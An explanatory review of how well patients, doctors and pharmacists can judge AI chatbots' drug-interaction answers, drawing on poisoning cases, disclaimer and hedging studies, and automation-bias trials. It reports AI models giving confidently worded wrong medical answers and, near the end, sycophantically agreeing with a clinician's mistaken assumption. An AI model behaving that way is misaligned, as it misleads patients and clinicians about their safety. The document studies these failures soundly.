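To check an interaction explanation, patients first need a complete list of their medicines. They forget eye drops, herbal remedies, over-the-counter painkillers and drugs that a hospital supplies. Someone who takes six medicines and forgets to list one leaves out five of the 15 possible pairs. The chatbot's answer may be right about the other ten and still miss a dangerous interaction among the five.

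Kidney function is even harder for patients to report. The risk of taking methotrexate with naproxen, for example, depends on it. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and people can lose much of it without feeling ill. A chatbot could ask for the latest test result, but many patients would not have it to hand, and some would wrongly reply that their kidneys are fine.

Even when the explanation is accurate, a patient may not be able to tell how serious a warning is. "Rare but serious muscle damage" could describe a risk of one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. One reader will ignore it and another will stop taking the statin for good. The patient may be reading such a warning for the first time, while a pharmacist has seen many and knows which ones usually lead to a change of treatment.

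Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. If a chatbot writes that doctors often prescribe methotrexate with an anti-inflammatory painkiller but doesn't mention the routine blood tests, a patient who has skipped them for six months will find nothing in the answer to worry about.

France's national health authority, HAS (2026), advises people to ask a chatbot for its sources and read them. This is good advice for a question about two named drugs, and the leaflet in the box is an obvious first source. Reading the sources can expose a false statement or an invented reference. It is less useful when the patient forgot to mention a medicine, because the sources, like the answer, will be about the wrong combination.

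### The bromide case

The best-documented example of a user failing to catch bad information is a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that he had read about the dangers of salt, consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet, and bought the bromide online. He later came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he was seeing and hearing things that were not there.

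Doctors once used bromide as a sedative. Chronic bromide poisoning, or bromism, was common in the early 20th century, when it was linked to nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. The man's blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range.

Nobody but the man is known to have seen the conversation. His doctors never obtained the chat log and inferred that he had probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He may have read advice from the chatbot to eat bromide, or he may have taken an answer about replacing chloride with bromide for another use, such as cleaning, and applied it to his food. The second possibility would resemble the misunderstandings between users and models in the Oxford trial.

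Either way, he kept taking it for three months. A person who is being poisoned slowly has little reason to doubt the original advice, and by the time his symptoms were severe, they had impaired the judgement he needed to find the cause. The doctors learned about ChatGPT only because he told them once his psychosis was under control.

### The French agency's warning

On 26 November 2026 France's medicines agency, ANSM, published *Médicaments et traitements*, a warning that an AI's advice about medicines can be dangerous. The agency had recorded eight cases between 2024 and 2026. Olcina (2026) reports in *Vous demandez des conseils médicaux à ChatGPT ?* that the patients were aged 17 to 89 and that half of them were 18 or younger. Two had taken too much paracetamol, and a pregnant woman had taken too much of a migraine medicine after following an AI's instructions. The agency is also concerned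 about people who stop a treatment they need.

Olcina is probably wrong to describe all eight cases as overdoses. In *Automédication par l'intelligence artificielle*, Chauvin (2026) lists one in which a patient received the wrong product after software mistranslated a prescription. What's Up Doc (2026), in *Surdosages, erreurs de traduction... Quand l'IA se trompe sur les médicaments*, calls the eight cases medication incidents and reports that one led to a hospital stay.

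Eight cases cannot show how often such harm occurs. Chauvin cites OpenAI's figure of more than 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health every week. Comparing the eight cases with that figure would understate the risk, because the figure is worldwide and the French count includes only cases that someone connected with a chatbot and then reported. ANSM believes the true number is higher. The reports also cannot establish what these patients would have done without a chatbot, since people took too much paracetamol before chatbots existed.

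None of the cases in these articles involved a harmful combination of medicines. This is weak evidence that such harm is rare, because an interaction is harder to trace than an overdose. If a 70-year-old on simvastatin develops muscle pain while taking an antibiotic for a chest infection, he and his doctor may well blame the infection. To report the case, the doctor would have to suspect the antibiotic and then find out that a chatbot had called the combination safe. By Patel and colleagues' estimate, severe muscle breakdown from such a combination is also so rare that a few reports from one country could easily include no cases of it.

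### Users who have no clinician to ask

Many people cannot easily reach a doctor or pharmacist and would otherwise search the web. A chatbot is useful to them if its answers are better than what they would find on their own, even if a pharmacist's would be better still. A warning that persuades them to avoid the chatbot could leave them worse off.

The Oxford trial is the most direct evidence on this point, because its control group mostly searched the web or relied on their own knowledge. In a summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off doing that than using a chatbot. The trial supports this for identifying conditions, but it found no significant difference between the groups in deciding what to do.

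Google now places AI-written summaries above many search results, so someone who avoids chatbots may still read a model's answer. Olcina reports that experts called some of Google's health summaries dangerous, partly because the summaries didn't account for the reader's age and sex.

The best current models may well be more useful than a web search when a patient asks directly about two named drugs. A web page about tacrolimus can list dozens of interactions, and the patient has to find the right one and understand it. GPT-5.1 answered nearly all such questions well in Kudaş's test, but the graders were pharmacists and a physician, and patients might not have understood the answers as well.

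The argument is much weaker when a pharmacist is available. ANSM advises people who are unsure about a medicine to ask a pharmacist, who can often answer without an appointment and look up what else the patient takes. A chatbot that is better than a web search can still do harm if patients use it instead of asking a pharmacist.

The people most open to AI advice may also be the least likely to discuss it with a clinician. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, participants who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent. Earlier research they cite links this scepticism to having no regular doctor and to delaying or avoiding visits. These people could benefit more than most from a correct answer, but if the answer is wrong, a clinician is less likely to find out in time.

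## What disclaimers say and whether they change behaviour

People who cannot judge an interaction explanation might still use it safely if a warning persuaded them to check it first. Some warnings are the same on every answer, such as "This is not medical advice" or "This chatbot can make mistakes." Others express uncertainty about a specific answer, such as "I'm not sure, but..." The evidence that readers respond to warnings is better for expressed uncertainty than for fixed warnings.

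### ExDDI's ethics statement

Sun and colleagues published ExDDI with a three-sentence ethics statement in an appendix. They write that the model should help researchers identify new interactions but "may sometimes produce erroneous outputs", that practitioners should use their expertise to judge how reliable its output is, and that the models and data are "not intended for use as medical advice".

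The warning that answers are sometimes wrong is true but hard to act on, because the risk of error varies widely. In the researchers' own tests, the staged version gave the wrong yes-or-no answer for 2% of pairs when both drugs were in its training data and for 29% when neither was. A reader who knew those two figures would check answers about new drugs far more carefully.

Relying on practitioners' expertise assumes that they have something to check the output against. For two established drugs, a pharmacist can check the BNF. But ExDDI would be most useful for drugs too new to have an entry, and for those, a pharmacist can often judge only whether the mechanism sounds plausible. Some of the wrong explanations sounded plausible, including the one about blood sugar for diazoxide and ertugliflozin.

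The claim about medical advice describes what the developers intended but doesn't change what the output looks like. The same paper prints GPT-3.5's answer about daunorubicin, a cancer drug, and zinc sulfate, a pair with no recorded interaction. The answer recommends taking them a few hours apart in case zinc reduces the absorption of daunorubicin. This is wrong because doctors give daunorubicin directly into a vein, so zinc in the gut cannot affect its absorption. Most readers would still call the recommendation medical advice, and someone who saw it in an app would probably never see the appendix.

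### What a disclaimer is for

A developer may add a disclaimer to inform readers, declare the product's intended use, or shift responsibility for errors to someone else. The same disclaimer can serve one of these purposes well and another poorly.

A disclaimer informs readers only if they notice and understand it and it is relevant to the decision they face. It also needs to point them to a next step, such as calling a pharmacist, which "This is not medical advice" does not do.

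A declaration of intended use matters mostly to hospitals, regulators and other developers. ExDDI's statement serves them fairly well, since a hospital considering the model for its prescribing system could see that its developers had built a research tool. But a declaration is credible only if the rest of the product is consistent with it. If a company promotes a chatbot as a place to ask about medicines but rules out medical use in the small print, customers are more likely to remember the promotion.

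Shifting responsibility may change who pays for an injury, but it does not make the injury less likely. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026), a study of chatbots' remedy recommendations, similarly concludes that medical disclaimers may be necessary to protect AI companies from liability, but that inconsistent or arbitrary ones are unlikely to improve users' trust or health.

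### How often disclaimers appear

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines, including 100 about medication safety and drug interactions. In early 2025 they put each question three times to 17 language models released since 2022. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

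These averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2024 average of 7.5% covers nine models, but about 6.4 percentage points of it came from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. The other eight averaged little more than 1%.

The decline also barely affected answers about drug interactions, because disclaimers on those were already rare. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and interactions. The rate for medication questions across all years and models was 2.5%. The models from 2023 and 2025 included none on these questions, so nearly all the disclaimers must have come from models released in 2024. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers may have concentrated on emotionally sensitive subjects and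 underestimated the risks of wrong answers about medicines.

These figures depend on a strict definition of a disclaimer. The researchers counted only explicit statements about the model's limits, such as "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice". They did not count advice to consult a doctor, because it does not describe those limits. The distinction is reasonable, but "ask a pharmacist before you take these together" may help a patient more than a reminder that a chatbot is not a doctor.

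Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted disclaimers and advice to see a professional in AI answers to medical questions. Four models available in July 2025 each answered 227 messages that real patients had sent to online doctors. The study rated the answers on a five-level scale: no disclaimer, a general disclaimer, advice to see a professional if symptoms persisted, advice to see one in any case, and advice to see one urgently. The models advised consulting a professional in 97% of the 908 answers, and all four gave stronger advice when the case was more urgent.

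| | Sharma and colleagues | Reis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Common searches, a fifth of them about medication safety and interactions | Patients' messages about undiagnosed symptoms |
| What counted | Explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional | Disclaimers and advice to see a professional |
| Result for Grok 3 | 0% of answers had a disclaimer | 89% of answers advised seeing a professional, either in any case or urgently |

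The results for Grok 3, which both studies tested, suggest that much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Reis also recorded only the highest level in each answer. An answer with both "I am not a doctor" and "see your GP" counted as a referral, so the results cannot show how many answers would have met the stricter definition.

The questions differed too. An answer about an unexplained symptom naturally ends with "see a doctor", and the study by Reis excluded messages from people already receiving treatment for their complaint, so the high referral rate may not apply to someone who asks whether two of their medicines interact.

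Both studies sent their questions through the models' programming interfaces, so they did not measure the fixed notices that chatbot companies display around a conversation. *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, quotes the notice that OpenAI used in January 2026, which warned that ChatGPT can make mistakes and suggested checking important information. Counts of disclaimers also go out of date quickly. In the homeopathy study, refusals to recommend a remedy clustered on particular dates, which suggests that they depended more on changes to the chatbots than on the patient's complaint.

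### Why a warning on every answer cannot identify the wrong ones

When a chatbot puts the same warning on every answer, new users may learn that errors happen, but they can't use the warning to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. If 10% of all answers are wrong, then 10% of the answers with the warning are wrong too. A warning helps users judge which answers to doubt if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

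The formula for positive predictive value, used above for the medication reviews, also applies to warnings. If wrong and right answers are equally likely to carry a warning, the answers with warnings are wrong as often as answers overall. This is true whether the warning appears on every answer or on a random tenth of them.

Suppose a chatbot gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a flag appears on 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The flag then appears on 60 wrong answers and 90 right ones. So 40% of flagged answers are wrong (60 of 150), compared with about 5% of unflagged answers (40 of 850). The next table applies the same flag to chatbots with different error rates.

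| All answers that are wrong | Flagged answers that are wrong | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 11% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 40% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 72% | 16% |

If 10% of answers were wrong, a reader who checked only the flagged answers would check 150 of 1,000 and could find 60 of the 100 errors. To find all 100, the reader would have to check every answer, so the chatbot would save little time. Readers may also take the absence of a flag as a sign of safety, which might make the 40 unflagged errors more dangerous than they would have been without any flags.

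People can learn little from a very common warning. In the answers that Reis collected, the models advised seeing a professional, either in any case or urgently, in 156 of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions, but also in 617 of the other 748. Of the answers with this advice, 20% concerned high-urgency cases, compared with 18% of all answers. The models were much more selective in advising people to seek help urgently. Only 15 of the 213 answers with that advice concerned low-urgency cases, although such cases made up a third of the questions.

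*Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional patients with eye problems to test whether disclaimers accompany dangerous answers. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that could cause harm, so a patient could not have relied on the disclaimer to identify risky answers.

### Experiments with general disclaimers

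Even a general warning could be useful if it made people more careful with every answer. Greussing and colleagues tested this in October 2023 with 508 adults in Germany. Participants read a conversation in which a chatbot explained the possible health risks of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered their ratings of objectivity, but the drop was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Participants' trust was much more closely related to their existing attitudes to chatbots than to the disclaimer.

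Some participants probably paid little attention to the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about what they had learned about the chatbot's data sources. But the results were much the same after excluding those who failed, so inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Greussing and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer may have been too generic. The experiment did not test whether a disclaimer helps people reject false information, because everything the chatbot wrote about sunscreen was correct.

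A disclaimer may increase trust. *Always Check Important Information!* (Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2025) reports three experiments with scientific texts attributed to AI. In the third, a basic disclaimer made no difference, but a disclaimer about either AI's strengths or its limitations raised credibility ratings. The effect of the limitations disclaimer is more worrying, because readers may take an admission of limits as a sign of honesty and so trust the text more.

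One participant in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory survey of 52 people, wrote that the disclaimer increased their confidence in the information because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Making the disclaimer bold or moving it to the top of the page did not significantly change how much influence people thought it had. The survey is weak evidence because it was small and its question probably did not measure influence well. People who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the highest-rated design.

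Trust ratings only indirectly indicate what people do. *But it sounded confident* (2026) asked participants whether they would seek a second opinion after reading a chatbot's medical answer. Disclaimers were modestly and inconsistently associated with willingness to seek one, and showed no association in a low-risk scenario about a rash. In written comments, participants asked for clearer statements of the chatbot's limits and stronger recommendations to seek care in serious cases.

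Some evidence suggests that disclaimers can change behaviour. Reis cites a 2021 experiment by Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary on conversational assistants, in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. A spoken disclaimer may be harder to skip than a printed one, although the experiment may also have differed from the others in other ways.

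These experiments suggest that a general disclaimer has a small and unreliable effect. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes a review by researchers who also considered warning labels a weak safeguard. But nobody in the sunscreen study, the three experiments on scientific texts or Todkar's survey had to decide whether to take two medicines together, and people might read a warning more carefully when they have to make that decision themselves.

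### Experiments with expressed uncertainty

Hedging a particular answer has a clearer effect. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people in the US answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Most also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, four of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

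| | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. The wording may matter because people interpret the two kinds of hedge differently. Participants who saw first-person hedges more often attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, while those who saw impersonal ones more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question.

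Hedges did not remove the harm done by wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its unhedged answers were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. This was partly because people who had the AI did less other research. About 93% of answers in the group without AI relied on an internet search, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged answers.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. They probably helped because they made people more cautious in general, and half of the AI's answers deserved caution. The same hedges might not help users of a more accurate model. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong (from 43.6% to 52.0%) and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right (from 92.2% to 89.2%). If these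 effects stayed the same, a random hedge would change accuracy by

8.4e − 3.0(1 − e)

percentage points, where e is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong. The result is a gain of 2.7 points when half the answers are wrong, but a loss of about 1.9 points when a tenth are. The break-even point is an error rate of about 26%. That figure is only illustrative, because it comes from an exploratory analysis and people might react differently to a more reliable system. But it shows why the experiment does not support hedging every answer from a model that is usually right.

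Users may also misread a hedge. Of the 186 participants who saw hedges, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer the question properly, which is a good reason to check the answer. A few thought it was avoiding liability or that its developers had restricted medical advice. Someone who takes "I'm not sure" as legal caution has less reason to doubt the answer. First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system again, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid them.

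*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found a much stronger response to hedges in a trivia game about capital cities. Twenty-five participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They looked up about 90% of the hedged answers and relied on about 90% of the confident ones. The effect was probably larger than in the medical experiment because participants had little to go on except the wording.

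They also relied on about 90% of the answers that expressed neither confidence nor doubt. Language models usually answer that way. When Zhou and colleagues gave exam questions to nine models from 2023 without mentioning confidence, only 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or uncertainty. A plain statement that two drugs do not interact may therefore persuade a reader as much as "I'm certain they don't".

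Prompts that asked for a level of confidence produced more hedges, but the hedges were a poor guide to accuracy. Hedged answers were wrong more often than confidently worded ones (68% versus 47%), but a reader who relied on the confident answers would still have been wrong almost half the time.

A few confident mistakes can also make later warnings less useful. In another version of the game, participants learned after each question whether they had been right to rely on the AI. For some of them, five of the AI's first 20 answers were confidently worded but wrong. These participants scored lower than those who saw no such answers, and their scores stayed lower in later rounds, when the wording again matched the answers' accuracy.

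Zhou and colleagues attribute the models' overconfidence partly to training on human feedback, because the people who compared answers tended to prefer those that expressed no uncertainty. This kind of training also contributes to sycophancy.

Newer models hedge somewhat better, though still not well. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted GPT-4o to express its confidence in five languages. About 15% of its most strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. Their Japanese results suggest that hedges have less effect when they are common. More than half of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence in Japanese were weak, and bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent. Rathi and colleagues connect this with Japanese speakers'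 routine use of such phrases. English speakers might learn to ignore hedges in the same way if a chatbot added one to every answer.

A developer who wants a more selective flag could ask the model the same question several times and flag answers that vary. The interaction test by Henry and colleagues, which gave GPT-4o each medication list five times, offers a rough estimate of how well this works. Without web search, flagging lists with varying answers would have marked about 54% of wrong answers and 28% of right ones. That is better than warning at random, but it would have raised more false alarms than the flag in the table, which marked 10% of right answers. It would also have missed every error that the model repeated consistently.

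### Whether disclaimers should be mandatory

Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer from a chatbot to include a disclaimer, worded to reflect how serious the case is and how likely misunderstanding is. They worry that users will mistake a fluent, authoritative answer for advice that a clinician has approved. A disclaimer takes almost no effort to add, and it may help someone who has never heard that chatbots invent facts. A fixed disclaimer also has an advantage over uncertainty expressed by the model, because it appears even when the model gives no sign that its answer is wrong.

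The main objection to general disclaimers is that many people seem to ignore them, and some may trust the text more because of them. Constant advice to see a professional can also send people to doctors unnecessarily, as Reis points out, and is of little use to someone who cannot reach one. Developers may also treat a disclaimer as protection and do less to prevent errors. Kim and colleagues advise regulators against blanket requirements to express uncertainty until there is more research, and recommend testing the wording with users before release.

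Some laws require a fixed disclaimer, but it protects patients too weakly to justify releasing a model that would otherwise be unsafe. A requirement to state the model's intended use is easier to defend, because the statement gives hospitals and other buyers useful information even if patients skip it.

Matching the warning to the seriousness of the case is a better idea, but it could fail where drug interactions are most dangerous. If a chatbot wrongly answers that simvastatin and clarithromycin are safe together, software that bases the warning on the answer would add only a mild one or none. The developer would need to base the warning on the drugs in the question instead. A patient who asked about simvastatin and any antibiotic could then see a prompt to check with a pharmacist before taking both, even if the answer was reassuring.

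## How well doctors and pharmacists catch a model's errors

Warnings protect patients mainly by sending them to a doctor or pharmacist, and tools made for clinicians rely on the same people to reject bad answers. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a 2026 review of AI in pharmacy practice, covers 196 papers that discuss harm from inaccurate output. Studies in the review call for human oversight, but most of the papers on hallucinations mention the risk only superficially. Experiments that test human oversight suggest that people miss many errors.

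### What each checker knows

A prescriber, such as a GP, usually knows why the patient takes each medicine, has the diagnoses and test results, and can change the prescription. But a GP may know little about how the body removes a drug that only hospitals use, and often has just a few minutes per patient.

Pharmacists have more training in drug interactions than doctors and look them up routinely. A community pharmacist can ask what the patient buys without a prescription, but often cannot see recent blood tests and usually has to contact the prescriber to change a treatment. A hospital pharmacist is more likely to have the patient's full record and to reach the doctor quickly.

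A specialist knows how much a particular interaction matters in practice. A rheumatologist may be comfortable with a patient taking methotrexate and naproxen together if they have regular blood tests, while a GP who read the same warning about the combination might stop one of the drugs. Specialists know less about the patient's other medicines. A rheumatologist, for example, may rarely prescribe epilepsy or HIV drugs.

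A researcher who reads a predicted interaction, such as one from ExDDI, has no patient to observe and often no reference entry to check it against. The researcher can judge whether the mechanism makes sense, search for case reports, and test in the laboratory whether one drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down the other. The explanation is only a hypothesis until someone runs that test. The result would be better evidence of the mechanism than anyone's judgment of the text, though it would not show how often patients are harmed.

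Clinicians often ask AI about subjects they know less well, where they are less likely to recognise a wrong answer. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) describes a study of 952,008 US clinicians who used an AI reference platform. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of their questions fell outside their own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. Relative to their numbers, physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform most.

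### What a proper check involves

Suppose a GP asks a model whether a patient who takes 80 mg of atorvastatin a day can have clarithromycin. The reply is that clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, atorvastatin may build up, and the patient should watch for muscle pain. All of this is true, and a GP who checked only whether it sounded plausible would probably approve it.

A proper check starts with the patient's full medicine list, taken from the record, recent hospital letters and the patient. The list might show that the patient also takes colchicine for gout. Clarithromycin can raise colchicine to dangerous levels, but the answer left this out because the GP's question did not mention colchicine.

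Next, the GP compares the answer with an independent source. SPS advises using a different antibiotic if possible, and otherwise pausing the statin or lowering its dose, so watching for muscle pain is not enough. Asking the same chatbot again is not an independent check, because a model can repeat a wrong answer every time, as GPT-4o sometimes did in Henry and colleagues' test.

The GP then has to judge how serious the interaction is for this patient. The high dose increases the risk, as would old age or poor kidney function. Finally, the GP needs to choose an action the patient can follow. An allergy might rule out the preferred antibiotic, and if the patient pauses the statin, someone has to tell them when to restart it.

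An answer that draws on several studies takes longer to check. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), by an American physician, divides the work into three steps: checking that the sources contain what the model attributes to them, that the model interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. The conclusion can be wrong even if every citation is accurate. For example, a model could correctly cite Mesgarpour and colleagues' finding of no added harm but wrongly conclude that simvastatin and clarithromycin are safe together, because the study was too small to settle that.

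AI may also have produced the medicine list that a clinician uses to check an explanation. Seugling reports in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (2026) that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, now allows AI to reconcile medication lists for its annual wellness visits, provided the clinician reviews the result. If the software leaves out a medicine and the clinician relies on its list, an explanation that omits that medicine will look complete.

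### Errors in drafted messages

Some US clinics use language models to draft replies to patients' messages for a clinician to edit and send. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch errors in such drafts. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises their simulation, in which 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 messages with AI-written drafts. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

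On average, the 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 13 and 15 doctors handled each error inadequately, and seven to nine sent each draft unedited.

Based on these figures, at least four doctors edited each flawed draft but left the error in place. A clinic that counted edits as proof of review would therefore have wrongly treated those drafts as properly checked. Asking the doctors would not have exposed the problem either, since 90% considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use. The test included only four flawed drafts, so the miss rate could be quite different for other kinds of error.

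Junior clinicians did worse in a September 2026 study that Ashoo describes. They detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. They were no better at catching errors when the clinical stakes were higher, though many plans for human oversight assume that clinicians will check the dangerous cases more carefully.

### Trials of automation bias

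Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that measured it in 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions and conventional resources. Half the physicians received the model's original suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

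| | Original advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The second group's reasoning scores averaged 14.0 points lower than the first group's (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). This difference probably understates the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half the second group's suggestions were unaltered. If the two groups did equally well on the cases with unaltered suggestions, flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the others (14.0 ÷ 0.5). The effect on physicians who read the advice may have been larger still, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

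The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. In a simulated diagnosis study with 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to prevent automation bias. Ashoo goes further and concludes that the training made no difference, but every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot rule out that untrained physicians would have done even worse.

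Experience helps more, but it does not solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
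| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not have known which readers were likely to catch an error. If the same holds for drug questions, the recent graduates who use AI reference tools most may also be the most likely to accept a mistake.

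Better design may recover some of the lost accuracy. In a June 2026 trial with 72 physicians, accuracy cues raised scores by 7.6 points. This is roughly half the drop that flawed advice caused among the physicians in Pakistan, although scores from different trials are only loosely comparable.

Evidence from real clinics is more mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial that looked for signs that doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, which the researchers consider compelling evidence against direct copying. It is weaker evidence that the doctors checked the assessments, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually agreed with the doctors and nobody checked anything. In the Kenyan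 clinics mentioned earlier, more than half of the harmful recommendations reached the clinicians' final notes.

### Pharmacists working with a model

Pharmacists are the natural people to check an interaction explanation, but most of the trials above tested doctors on diagnosis. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* is more relevant because it compared pharmacists alone, pharmacists with a model, and the model alone at finding drug-related problems in cases from 16 medical specialties. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024.

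| | Pharmacist alone | Pharmacist with the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of drug-related problems found | 46% | 61% |
| Share of reported problems that were real | 52% | 57% |

The model seems to have helped pharmacists find more problems without making a larger share of their reports wrong. Even with its help, they missed 39% of the problems. The difference in accuracy between the pharmacist alone, the model alone, and the two together was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the study does not establish that the combination is better than either one alone.

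The pharmacist and model together were more accurate than the pharmacist alone in every category except wrong doses, where they were less accurate. A pharmacist can check a dose against a reference in seconds, but some may have skipped this check because the model had not flagged a problem. Whatever the reason, a pharmacy using such a tool would want to keep a separate dose check.

*Real-world evaluation of large language models in detecting drug-related problems* (2026) compares models with clinical pharmacists in haematology, where cancer drugs and long medicine lists make reviews difficult. This concordance study measures how often the two agree, but agreement alone cannot show who is right when they differ. In a Dutch study by ten Hoope and colleagues, for example, the professionals had missed some of the model's valid proposals.

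Pharmacists also work with AI on a much simpler task, checking that the pills in a bottle match the prescription. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, each participant checked 200 filled prescriptions, half of them with AI help. The screen showed a picture of the correct pill beside the one in the bottle, and the AI indicated whether their imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. One version of the display also showed the AI's uncertainty.

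A pharmacist can check each of those four judgements by looking at the two pictures. To check an interaction explanation, the pharmacist has to find and read a reference, because a patient's enzymes are not visible. This difference matters because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

### When a clinician's errors and a model's errors add up

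A second checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a doctor is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and a model is wrong in 10, independently of the doctor. Both will be wrong in only about two cases. When only one is wrong, their disagreement could prompt someone to look again.

But doctors' and models' errors are often not independent. Seugling describes a recent paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. Sycophancy is one way this could happen. If a doctor states a mistaken view in 20 out of 100 questions and the model agrees with it 60% of the time, both will be wrong in 12 of those cases, and the doctor will be more confident.

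If a doctor asks how many hours apart a patient should take simvastatin and clarithromycin, the model's answer is more likely to repeat the mistaken assumption that spacing the doses makes the combination safe. A more neutral question, such as "How should I manage this combination?", makes the answer more likely to correct that mistake.

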